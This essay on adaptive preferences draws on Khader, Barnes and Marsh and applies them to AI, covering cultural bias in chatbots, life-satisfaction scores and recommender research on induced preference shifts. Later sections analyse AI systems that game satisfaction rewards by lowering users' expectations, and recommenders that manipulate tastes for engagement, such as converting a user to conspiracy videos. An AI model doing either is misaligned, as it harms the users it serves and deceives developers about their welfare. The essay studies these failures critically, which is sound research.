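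The definition does not support overriding a woman who refuses. It gives an institution a reason to talk with her and improve her conditions. If neither would ever change her mind, her preference does not meet the third condition, however much it harms her. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer flourishing are difficult cases for her theory. Persuasion can also do harm. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), which supports Khader's general approach, recommends dividing "preferences" into beliefs, choices, desires and values. Correcting a belief about dirty water may cause a person little distress, but changing a value central to her sense of self can cause distress and inner conflict. Some communities hold certain values so sacred that merely weighing them against other goods violates them. A Pirzada woman who thinks of her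 burqa this way might find even a polite discussion of its drawbacks hard to bear.

### A girl who agrees to marry

Khader discusses a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose. Girls who finish school cannot find decent jobs, and marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career, but she cannot change the economy on her own, and she would lose too much by refusing the match.

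Leaving school early to marry plausibly conflicts with her basic flourishing, she made the decision in poverty, and she would probably change her mind if a decent job were waiting for her. All three conditions seem to hold, so the definition classifies her preference as inappropriately adaptive. That looks like the wrong result, because nothing is wrong with what she wants. She prefers school and a career to marriage, and marriage to school followed by destitution. Khader says that in cases like this institutions should change only the person's circumstances. The reviewer asks why we should then call the preference adaptive at all, rather than simply a choice made in bad circumstances.

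The objection is good, and it suggests separating the two parts of Khader's third condition. Suppose that another girl accepts a similar match and also believes, after reflection, that women should not earn money. If an employer offers both girls a decent job, the one who dreamt of a career will take it and the other may refuse. The question of persuasion arises only with the girl who refuses. An institution that improves the options before discussing anyone's values will find out which girl it is dealing with, and often it won't need to discuss values at all.

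Judged by her choice, the marriage satisfies the first girl's preference. A capability standard also takes into account that she cannot both finish school and support herself, which is the problem to fix. Creating jobs would take nothing away from her, but forbidding the marriage might remove her only way out of poverty. Khader would remove that option only if another realistic one replaced it and the girl herself recognised it as realistic. The main objection to a ban with nothing to replace the marriage is that it would leave the girl worse off. That objection does not depend on her age, although many people think a state may be firmer with a child than with an adult, and Narayan's test of autonomy covers only adults.

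### Personal connections and the chatbot that helps people use them

AI developers face a similar decision about which wants to doubt. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that values and institutions can keep each other in a bad state. One example is hiring through personal connections, which Arabic speakers call *wasta*. If nearly every applicant has a relative put in a word, an applicant who relies on her qualifications will lose, so she finds a relative too. If hardly anyone did this, she would do better to rely on her qualifications. Either pattern can sustain itself, and people who live with the first for long enough may come to see favouring relatives as a moral duty. A chatbot that gives advice its local users approve of will help them ask relatives for recommendations, and so help to keep the practice going.

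Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that local preferences cannot override. They say developers should train systems to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above the floor, systems should adapt to their users' language and customs, and to real disagreements such as how much weight to give the family versus the individual.

Kazeev and Phan's evidence also shows how hard it is to tell whether a preference is adapted. In the latest wave of the World Values Survey they draw on, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through *wasta* was common. Kazeev and Phan list this among majority-held values, but it is a belief about how hiring works, and someone who hates the practice could give the same answer. Fewer than half of Iraqis and Lebanese called taking a bribe "never justifiable", which is closer to a value,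 though it does not show that the rest approve. They also cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30 percent of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap suggests that many adults take part in a practice they do not believe in, much as the Pirzada women do.

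Kazeev and Phan at least avoid the one-sidedness that Jaggar complained of. They look for the same pattern in rich countries and cite a survey in which 68 percent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. They also call the attitudes they criticise rational adaptations to bad institutions rather than defects of character.

The floor does not help much with purdah, however. Kazeev and Phan defend it against the charge of Western bias by arguing that each item has an external benchmark, such as reality for accuracy, and they say gender roles have none. But they also want chatbots to reject wife-beating, even where most people accept it, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are not enough to explain why. Where the law permits it, a man can beat his wife without anyone saying anything false. Their position also needs the premise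 that the beating is bad for her whatever her neighbours think, which is a claim about basic flourishing of the kind Khader and Nussbaum defend.

### How far models lean towards Western values

If an AI system is to judge whether a preference is adaptive, its own values matter. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audits three leading models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, using ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries and written in seven languages. It scores 840 answers against the World Values Survey, and a positive score means that a model leaned further towards individualism than the country's people did. The average was +0.76. Nigeria had the highest score, at +1.85, and India had +0.82. Only Japan had a negative score, −0.43, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes of the Japanese that no longer match their survey answers. The lean towards individualism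 was larger for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed for dilemmas about authority at work.

All three models changed their answers when told which country a person came from. Writing in the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4. Earlier models may have been less flexible. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five GPT models whose values stayed close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries whatever cultural context the prompt specified. Tuning on human feedback may be part of the cause. Research reviewed in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models tuned this way lean towards the opinions of liberal, wealthy, well-educated Americans.

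Narayan described two mistakes people make when judging a distant woman, which are to assume that she reacts exactly as they would or that she is completely different. The scores for Nigeria and India look like the first mistake, and the score for Japan looks like the second.

It is not necessarily a fault for a model to differ from the national average, because an average hides disagreements like those among the Pirzada women and gives a husband's opinion of purdah the same weight as his wife's. A model that matched Nigerian survey answers perfectly would tell a Nigerian woman what most people around her already think. But the audit suggests that these models are not neutral judges of whether her acceptance of her family's wishes is an adaptation. They start closer to one side, especially on marriage and gender roles, where outsiders are quickest to suspect adaptation. Khader gives a human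 parallel in the French debate over Muslim headscarves, in which many people treated their own customs about how women should appear in public as requirements of equality.

Users may also find it hard to notice a slight slant in a helpful assistant's advice. Narayan observes that people can see blatant oppression more clearly than the subtle kind. A Pirzada woman who trips into a drain knows how the veil hinders her, but users get no such reminder that the advice is slanted.

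### What a chatbot would have to do

Suppose a woman in Kano, Nigeria, asks a chatbot to help her write to her fiancé's parents, agreeing to give up her job after the wedding. A system that serves her stated preference will write a gracious letter, while one that treats the preference as adapted may urge her to keep the job or weaken the letter without telling her. Under Khader's approach, the system would write the letter and, if she is willing to talk, ask whether she wants to stop working, whether she will have money of her own, and what would happen if she suggested working part-time. Her answers may show that she is giving up the job for something she values more, in which case the system has nothing to correct. If she says she is afraid of what her in-laws would do, she may need the name of a local organisation more than a discussion of her values.

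To judge well whether a secluded woman's preference is adapted, an AI system would have to assess her situation by basic goods such as health, safety and enough to eat, not by whether she has a career. It would also have to be as ready to question a London banker who says he is happy working eighty hours a week.

A chatbot could meet Khader's third condition only in part. It can help a woman examine a preference, but it can seldom give her better conditions, and the girl who agreed to marry needed a job far more than a conversation. Under this condition, a person's readiness to change her mind also counts as evidence about her old preference. That evidence is weak if the chatbot could have talked her out of anything. It would have to give her reasons she can reject, and accept her refusal when she does.

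The harder problem is that the woman in Kano can correct the chatbot during their conversation, but this usually won't change the standard its developer trained into it, for her or for anyone else. When an aid worker deliberates with women in a village, by contrast, what they say can change the worker's idea of flourishing. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of their floor with its rationale and let affected communities challenge it. This would help people with the education and time to organise a challenge, but a woman whose family limited her schooling is unlikely to be among them.

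Scale also makes errors harder to find. If an aid worker misjudges the women of one village, a colleague in the next village may notice. A model that misjudges Nigerian brides will do so in every conversation, and comparing it with a second model may not reveal the error, since the audit found that Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned towards individualism by almost exactly the same amount. Developers could give local organisations, such as those that defended Amina Lawal, a say in how a model discusses marriage and dress in their region, but they would still have to choose which organisations speak for women who disagree with one another.

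## Lottery winners and people with disabilities: what reported life satisfaction can show

A developer who does not want to judge whose preferences have adapted could ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and train an AI system to raise their scores. Each person would answer for herself, so nobody would need to draw up a list of goods or decide what the woman in Kano really wants. Her answer would also cover her whole life, while a rating covers one chatbot reply. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, report that among countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, 85 percent of those with a national well-being framework include life satisfaction in it. By contrast, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 768 studies of AI's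 effects on people's well-being and found that hardly any dealt with how satisfied people are.

Life satisfaction differs from preference satisfaction, because a person can get what she wants and be disappointed by it. But Sen's objection applies to both, since someone who is underfed and has learnt to expect little may score well on either. The seriousness of the objection depends on hedonic adaptation, the drift of felt satisfaction back towards its earlier level after circumstances change. If people always drifted all the way back, a high score would show only that their circumstances had not changed much recently.

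### Lottery wins and disabling accidents

The most famous evidence for complete adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness 4.00 on average, the comparison group 3.82 and the paralysed people 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend (3.33 against 3.82).

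Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the study shows neither that lottery winners are no happier than anyone else nor that paralysed people are just as happy, although many writers have since cited it for both claims. The paralysed people were less happy, by a margin too large to put down to chance. The winners were slightly happier. That difference could be chance, but if answers typically vary by about a point from person to person, a comparison of two groups of 22 will usually miss a true difference of half a point. The psychologists also interviewed everyone only once, so they could not observe anyone returning to an earlier level of happiness.

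Later researchers had far better data. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw, and compared people who had won large prizes with similar players who had not. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. So a developer who relies on people's own reports still has to choose between how they judge their lives and how they feel from day to day, and a system that improves one may do little for the other.

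Oswald and Powdthavee studied disability using a survey that returned to the same British households every year. They counted people as disabled if they described themselves as long-term sick or disabled and unable to work. People without a disability rated their life satisfaction at 5.28 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Disabled people who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes averaged 4.69, and those who could not do one or more of these averaged 4.05. Among 61 people who became disabled and answered for five years running, the average fell from 4.8 to 3.7 in the year it happened and recovered to 4.1 two years later.

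A more careful estimate of adaptation compares each person's score with their own scores in other years. Moderate disability lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points at first, and by about 0.2 points for someone who had already been disabled for three years. For severe disability, the figures were about 0.6 and 0.4. On these estimates, people adapt about halfway to moderate disability and about a third of the way to severe disability.

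These fractions depend on the statistical method and the sample. With a method that also draws on differences between people, Oswald and Powdthavee found no adaptation, and the psychologist Richard Lucas, working independently on the same data, concluded that there is essentially none. But when Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who had stayed in the survey throughout, they could not rule out complete adaptation to moderate disability. Still, in most of these estimates disabled people's scores stay below their starting level for years, so reported satisfaction carries some information about a lasting change in someone's life.

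### Feeling better, or using the scale differently

If a woman's life satisfaction score rises from 5 to 6 in the year after an accident, she may feel better, or she may feel the same and have changed what she means by a 6. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine a respondent thinking, "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled". They doubt that this explains their results, partly because long-standing disability still lowers the scores. That rules out a complete change of scale, but a partial change could still make adaptation look larger than it is. Their stronger reply is that the same people also showed a recovery on a questionnaire about psychiatric distress.

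Economists have argued over the same ambiguity in whole countries. Richard Easterlin observed that average reported satisfaction stays roughly flat over decades in which incomes grow. His explanation was that people's satisfaction depends on the gap between what they have and what they aspire to, and that aspirations rise with income. Critics answer that people may have become more satisfied and stricter in their marking. Prati and Senik write the two explanations as

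score = f(h(c, r))  (hedonic adaptation)

score = f(h(c), r)  (change in scale use)

Here c stands for a person's circumstances, r for the reference point she judges them against, h for how satisfied she actually is, and f for how she turns that feeling into a number. In the upper formula, a higher reference point makes her less satisfied, while in the lower one it changes only the number she reports. Both formulas produce the same series of scores, and Prati and Senik say that no study has yet definitively distinguished between them.

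Prati and Senik explore the second explanation by asking people to score their past lives on the scale they use today. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 out of 10 on average. In 1964, they rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92. If people remembered accurately, the difference would mean that the scale had become stricter. To correct for memory errors, Prati and Senik also asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to recall how satisfied they had been. The recalled scores were 0.12 points too low on average. The corrected scores show that Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled or more between 1959 and 2008, while the raw scores show no clear trend.

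The correction can also lower the figures. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but after correction their satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps on the 2018 scale. It would be odd if the war had made no difference, so this result supports the method. An AI system that relied on the raw scores would have missed the fall.

The full size of the American result is harder to accept. Prati and Senik assume that memory errors are the same on average however long ago the period was, and they chain the correction across ten five-year periods, so small errors can build up. They found that the trend would still rise with a much larger memory error. But their earlier paper, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, showed that happy people exaggerate how much their lives have improved and unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have got worse.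 A newly disabled woman who is miserable may therefore remember her old life as better than she rated it at the time.

Correcting for how people use the scale can also change the advice drawn from satisfaction scores. In German data from the 1980s, people's scores fell by 0.15 points in the year they had a child, but the corrected scores rose by between 0.05 and 0.20 points. A system that advised couples using the raw scores would count having a baby as a loss. For the 348 people in the same data who became disabled, the corrected estimates range from a loss of 0.15 points to a gain of 0.09, and the sample is too small to tell which is more accurate.

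A separate question is whether people treat the steps of the scale as equal, so that going from 3 to 4 means as much as going from 7 to 8. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that most people come close. They then recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates under slightly unequal steps. Effects usually kept the same direction, but their relative sizes often changed, including how much extra income would make up for losing a job. This is a problem for an AI system, which would need relative sizes to weigh, say, a better-paid job against more time with friends. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, interviewed people at length about how they chose their number and reached a more sceptical view.

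### A score that recovers while the person does not

A small model shows what could go wrong if a system aimed at the score. Suppose a woman's capability can be put on a single scale from 0 to 10. That is a large simplification. Her satisfaction is 7 plus half the gap between her capability and her reference point:

satisfaction = 7 + ½ × (capability − reference point)

A woman's capability and reference point both start at 8. Then she has to move to a town where she has no friends and cannot find work in her profession, and her capability falls to 4. In each later period, her reference point moves half of the remaining distance to her capability.

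| Period | Capability | Reference point | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

By the fourth period she is almost as satisfied as before, but she still has no friends and no proper job. If her wants shrink along with her reference point, then by a preference standard she has also nearly recovered. Her losses of satisfaction (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) total only 4 points even if they continue forever, but her capability is 4 points lower in every period she lives there.

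Suppose that in the first period, when she scores 5, a developer rewards an AI system for getting her to 6. The system can help her find work and people she likes, which raises her capability to 6. It can leave her capability at 4 and persuade her to expect less, so that her reference point falls from 8 to 6. Or it can change neither and get her to use the scale more generously, perhaps by reminding her of people who are worse off just before she answers. Her score is 6 in all three cases, but only the help with work and friends gives her more of what she lost.

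A hedonist would object that lowering her expectations also helps her if she really feels better. The hedonist is right about her feelings, and lowering expectations is sometimes the best thing to do. The pianist whose injured hand will not heal may welcome help caring less about performing. But the woman in the new town could still find friends, and if the system teaches her not to miss them, it removes her reason to look. If the system changes only how she uses the rating scale, she is no better off on any theory of wellbeing.

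The developer also has a reason to prefer the easier methods. Helping a stranger find friends is slow and may fail, while her expectations will fall without any help. If the system did nothing for three periods, her score would still rise from 5 to 6.75.

Under a capability standard, the system should help her with work and friends. It could do this without limiting her freedom by offering introductions and job leads that she can ignore, but refusing to talk to her in the evenings to push her out of the house would limit it somewhat.

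### Barnes's challenge

The table assumes that the woman's capability is 4. When the change in someone's life is a disability, somebody has to choose that number, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that people without disabilities are bad at choosing it. Many physically disabled people say that they are happy and value being disabled. A common reply is that they have merely adapted. Barnes regards this reply as a testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credit because of prejudice against her group. As evidence of prejudice, Barnes points out that people once thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight and being a woman was worse than being a man, and they did not listen to those they were judging.

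Barnes's *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) adds a second argument, which Marsh reconstructs in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?* (2019). If adaptation could explain away a disabled woman's contentment, it could explain away a gay man's too. A sceptic could tell him that he had adjusted to his circumstances and could no longer see the sad truth about his life. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the mere possibility that a person has adapted cannot be enough to discredit her. The sceptic also needs the premise that her condition is bad for her, which she denies. For physical disability, Barnes defends the opposite premise, the "mere-difference" view, on which disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. Barnes's *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* argues that critics of this view underrate how unusual the problem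 of evidence is in debates about disability.

Suppose a man loses the use of his legs, and his capability falls from 8 to 4 while his reference point stays at 8. Over the next three periods he learns to use a wheelchair well, modifies his home and returns to work, so his capability rises to 6, then 7, then 7.5. His satisfaction is 5 after the injury, then 6, 6.5 and 6.75, the same as hers in the table. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell his recovery from her resignation. Someone who assumes that a man who uses a wheelchair must still be at 4 will mistake his accurate report for adaptation.

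The dip and recovery in the British data do not count against Barnes because, as Marsh notes, becoming disabled can be hard even if being disabled is neutral. The lasting loss of life satisfaction is harder for her to explain. But the British researchers looked only at people who said they could not work, which leaves out most of the people Barnes has in mind, and their figures do not separate the effect of the condition from the effect of how employers and officials treat disabled people.

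Marsh accepts much of the argument but thinks it supports some claims better than others. If a deaf woman says that she values being deaf, people should believe her, since she knows what she values. If she says that she would have been no happier as a hearing person, her experience is less of a guide, because she has never lived that life. Marsh says the same of his own belief that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than as a philosopher in Minnesota. The claim that disabled people in general are no worse off has the least support, because disabled people disagree about it. Marsh quotes a writer with a bone disorder who values what she has learnt from living with it but still insists that the disorder is not good. He also cites a survey in which 58 percent of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, said they would not want doctors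 to revive them after a cardiac arrest.

These limits apply to everyone. A hearing man who is sure he would be miserable if he were deaf knows no more about deafness than a deaf woman knows about hearing. So Marsh's point is no reason to prefer his guess to her testimony.

A widow of Singur who calls herself healthy can be mistaken about a fact that a doctor could check. But a man in a wheelchair who says his life is good knows the condition of his legs, and a sceptic who doubts him disagrees about how much walking matters, which no medical examination can settle. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that the usual autonomy-based and wellbeing-based accounts of adaptive preference both rule out blanket claims that disabled people's assessments of their own lives are distorted.

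Jessica Begon offers capability theorists a way to take the testimony seriously without giving up their standard. She distinguishes two things people can mean when they call a preference adaptive. The preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person, or to what society owes her. A man who never goes to the cinema because it has steps may be right that his life is good without films. The cinema should still have a ramp, and saying so doesn't imply that he is irrational. The ramp costs the owner money but takes nothing from the man, who can still stay at home, whereas pressing him to have surgery he does not want would burden him.

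### Telling adaptation from accurate report

The most direct test is to look at what the person can do, without asking how satisfied she is. In the two stories above, the woman's capability in the last period is 4 and the man's is 7.5, and an observer could learn this by seeing how each of them lives. The observer would still have to ask them which abilities matter, or Barnes's complaint would apply again. Whether the man can walk is the wrong question if he cares about getting to work and to his daughter's school. *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* reports that 67 percent of people with spinal cord injuries in New Zealand were satisfied with their lives 18 months after the injury, and 78 percent after ten years. At ten years, people with less disability were more likely to be satisfied. This suggests that the answers still reflected people's actual situations,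 although some people may have lowered their expectations.

Other evidence can show whether her feelings have changed or only her use of the scale. Researchers can ask people about their mood several times a day, which leaves them less room to compare their lives with a standard. Oswald and Powdthavee cite a study that did this with kidney patients on dialysis and found little sign that they were less happy than healthy people. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* lists this method alongside rescoring the past and long interviews. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* proposes looking at behaviour. If people now score more strictly, a low score should predict big life decisions less well than it used to. None of these methods can distinguish the resigned woman from the man who has recovered, because both really do feel better.

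To tell resignation from a real preference, it helps to see what people do when they get the option they lacked. If the woman in the new town meets possible friends and her days fill up at once, her earlier contentment was probably resignation. If she has known both lives and still prefers the quiet one, her report deserves much more weight. Marsh makes the same point about a deaf person who used to hear. Turning an option down is weaker evidence than taking it, because people who have long done without something may refuse it out of habit, as Burchardt's research on school leavers suggests.

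As Jaggar's complaint implies, researchers should also apply these tests to people whose contentment nobody questions. Marsh argues that the usual grounds for doubting disabled people's reports would also be grounds for doubting everyone else's, since people without disabilities also get used to their lives and prefer what they know.

Rewarding an AI system for raising satisfaction creates a new reason, unrelated to disability, to doubt what people report. The system may have lowered a person's expectations or changed what she means by a rating of 7. This doubt is about the system, not her honesty or judgment, so the developer should have to show that she can now do more than before, and she should not have to prove that she is happy.

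## A simulated recommender that shifts its users' tastes: which baseline to judge it by

A developer who distrusts satisfaction scores but does not want to draw up a list of goods can ask how a person's preferences would have changed without the AI system's influence, and treat a large departure from that path as a warning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed the first version of this natural-shift baseline and tested it on a simulated recommender. They needed a simulation because researchers cannot directly observe a real person's tastes, or the tastes she would have had without the recommender.

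### How the simulated users work

A taste in the simulation is a direction, like a compass bearing, and so is each item the recommender can show. The value of an item to a user is

value = u · x

where u is her taste and x is the item. If both are arrows of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. An item at 270° is worth −0.77 to a user whose taste points to 130°, so she would rather not see it. If her taste moves to 270°, the same item is worth 1 to her, which is the most any item can be worth.

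In each round, the recommender shows a list, the user picks an item from it, and her taste then shifts. The researchers adapted the rule for this shift from an economic theory in which people choose their preferences partly for convenience. The user moves towards tastes she expects future lists to satisfy, but not so far that she loses too much of what she enjoys now. Like Elster's fox, she gives up on what she can't get, but she also learns to like what is available.

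Carroll and colleagues started the users with tastes near 130° and deliberately gave the recommender something to gain by moving them. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose more predictably than users with slightly different tastes, which made them easier to please. The simulation uses the same kind of choice formula that developers apply to ratings, with the reliability β set to 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. A user choosing between an item worth 1 and an item worth 0 therefore picks the better one 73 percent of the time at 80° and 98 percent at 270°.

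The researchers compared two kinds of training. Short-horizon training rewards a recommender for engagement with the current list. Long-horizon training rewards it for total engagement, so it can score higher by showing a user something she likes less today if that makes her easier to please later. Neither objective rewarded changing tastes as such, but long-horizon training moved users far from their starting tastes and gathered them in one small region. Short-horizon training did the same, but much more weakly.

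### Judging by the tastes users would have had

To measure the damage, Carroll and colleagues needed an estimate of how tastes would shift "naturally". Their ideal was a user who knows about all the available content and chooses freely among it. No such user exists, so they substituted a recommender that shows items at random and therefore has no aims of its own. They took the items users had picked from the trained recommender's lists and calculated how much the same users would have valued them if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. They also calculated the items' value using the users' initial tastes.

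A recommender with a penalty trains on the sum of all three values, with equal weight:

score = u(now) · x + u(start) · x + u(natural) · x

An item now earns a high score only if the user likes it, would have liked it at the beginning, and would have liked it if the recommender had not steered her. The results below are totals per simulated user, averaged over 1,000 users.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes |
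|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by almost a third, so this recommender ranks first if only users' current wants count. It ranks last by the natural-shift baseline, which uses the tastes they would otherwise have developed. With those tastes, users would on balance rather not have seen the items they picked. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender lost 30 percent of its engagement but scored 4.57 by natural tastes.

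The last row also shows a drawback. The items suited users' starting tastes (6.21) better than the tastes they had when they chose the items (5.28), so the recommender was partly serving tastes they no longer had. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system to try to keep people's preferences static, but a penalty based on starting tastes encourages that.

A real developer sees only clicks, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer tastes from past choices and predict how they would change under a recommender that no user had tried. Its estimates put the recommenders in the right order, which is the main thing a developer needs, but were much less reliable about how bad the worst one was. The network estimated that the long-horizon recommender's picks were worth 2.05 by natural tastes, when the true value was −1.09. A developer relying on the estimate would have known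 that the penalised version was better, but not that the original was doing harm by this measure.

The experiment shows that a recommender can have an incentive to shift its users' tastes and that a penalty can counter it, but not how often this happens. The researchers built an environment in which shifting tastes would benefit the recommender, and they say real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways, for instance through their beliefs about the world.

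The random recommender also has a problem as a baseline. Under random recommendations, the simulated users' tastes drifted away from 130° towards the other of the two predictable regions, though less tightly. This makes sense, since users still adjust to what they expect to see, and a random list reflects whatever the catalogue contains. If most of a video site's catalogue were celebrity gossip, its users' "natural" tastes would drift towards gossip. The baseline removes the recommender's influence but leaves everything else that people adapt to.

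### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, generalised the problem beyond recommenders. The standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. The new model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ, which in turn changes the reward function.

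Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy content. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each exposure after his conversion is worth +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original outlook. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0. If each round counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, converting him over n rounds earns

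−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

This is 0 after two rounds and 800 after ten, so a system that plans three or more rounds ahead will convert him. The original Bob would have rated each of the ten exposures −100, for a total of −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues argue that long-horizon recommenders maximise this kind of sum in practice, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment and training adds the clicks up. They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person can move irreversibly from one reward function to another. If the best long-run average reward after the change is even slightly higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by changing her.

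Shortening the horizon is an unreliable remedy. It rules out slow forms of manipulation and removes the incentive for some others, but it also makes the system ignore the later harms of its influence. Clickbait, for example, increases engagement today but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a short-horizon system keeps showing it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

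### Eight notions of alignment

If the person's reward function can change, developers have to decide which version counts. The 2024 paper compares eight answers. The table applies them to Bob, starting from his original outlook.

| What the system maximises | Whose view counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each round | The system converts him | It pays to make people easier to please |
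| Final reward | The self at the end | The system converts him, even with only one round | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | The system leaves him alone | It can lock people into their first views |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves he would have become without the system | The system leaves him alone | It gives up on improving people's natural path |
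| Real-time reward with no influence allowed | The self living through each round | The system leaves him alone | It may permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for one round only | The system leaves him alone | It misses later costs, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | This depends on the designers | Someone has to choose the correct self |
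| Unanimous improvement on inaction | Every self he could become | The system leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

Two of these resemble ordinary practice. Training a recommender over a long horizon is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on human ratings is close to final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced their judgment.

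Even initial reward, which looks like the safest baseline, causes trouble if Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. The system then keeps showing him the videos and wins him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would never get round to it on his own and would hate the life if he did. A system that judges by his initial self will push him into poetry and keep him there, leaving him worse off by 10 in every round. A system that uses natural shifts will do the same, because without it he would have kept the ambition. A natural-shift baseline therefore guarantees only that the system judges its results by what people would have wanted on their natural path, not that it will leave them on that path.

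The paper's own proposal is to require unanimous improvement, which means a system may influence someone only if every version of her that could result thinks the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. It is the only rule in the table that ensures no version of a person would have been better off without the system. For Bob, though, the only policy that passes is inaction, since the original Bob objects to the videos. The paper finds that all eight notions either risk influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

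### The baseline and the objective standard

Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose the recommender offers literacy classes instead of conspiracy videos. A woman who sees no point in reading gives the first class −100 and, once she has begun to read, gives every later class +100. Her satisfaction over ten classes sums to 800, while judging the classes by what she would have wanted without them gives −1,000. Both totals are the same as Bob's, so both programmes pass by the first measure and fail by the second. To recommend the classes and reject the videos, a developer has to know that reading is good for her and that believing conspiracy theories is not good for him, which the numbers don't show.

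An objective standard supplies this by measuring whether the woman can now read a contract or a medicine label, which doesn't depend on when anyone asks her whether she likes the classes. It also handles the opposite kind of case better. A widow in Bengal who had stopped expecting to be well would probably have gone on expecting little if nobody had interfered, so her resignation is her natural path. A system that helps her live with it meets the natural-shift standard perfectly, while one that persuades her to see a doctor does worse the more it raises her expectations. An objective standard would count the doctor's visit as a gain.

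A natural-shift baseline excludes any changes the AI system causes in what people want, so the system cannot raise its score by causing them. But the baseline still reflects changes caused by poverty, custom or a bad catalogue. If those lower what a user would have wanted, the system can meet the standard by offering her less.

But the baseline needs no theory of the good, so it avoids most of the quarrel about who drew up the list. It also detects influence that an objective standard misses. Suppose a recommender turns thousands of jazz listeners into country fans because country fans click more predictably. Their capabilities are much the same as before, and no sensible list of goods ranks jazz above country, yet many people would object to a company deciding what they like for its own convenience. The simulated recommender is a pure example. The simulation doesn't specify what lies at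 80° or 270°, so a capability standard can't be used to judge it, and only a comparison with where users would otherwise have gone can show that something is wrong.

An objective standard can also be too lenient about how a result is achieved. If a health app uses invented statistics to frighten a man into running, it would score well on a measure of his health alone. A capability theorist can reply that the lie weakens his ability to make up his own mind, which also matters. That is a good reply, but it requires measuring this ability, which is much harder to observe than fitness.

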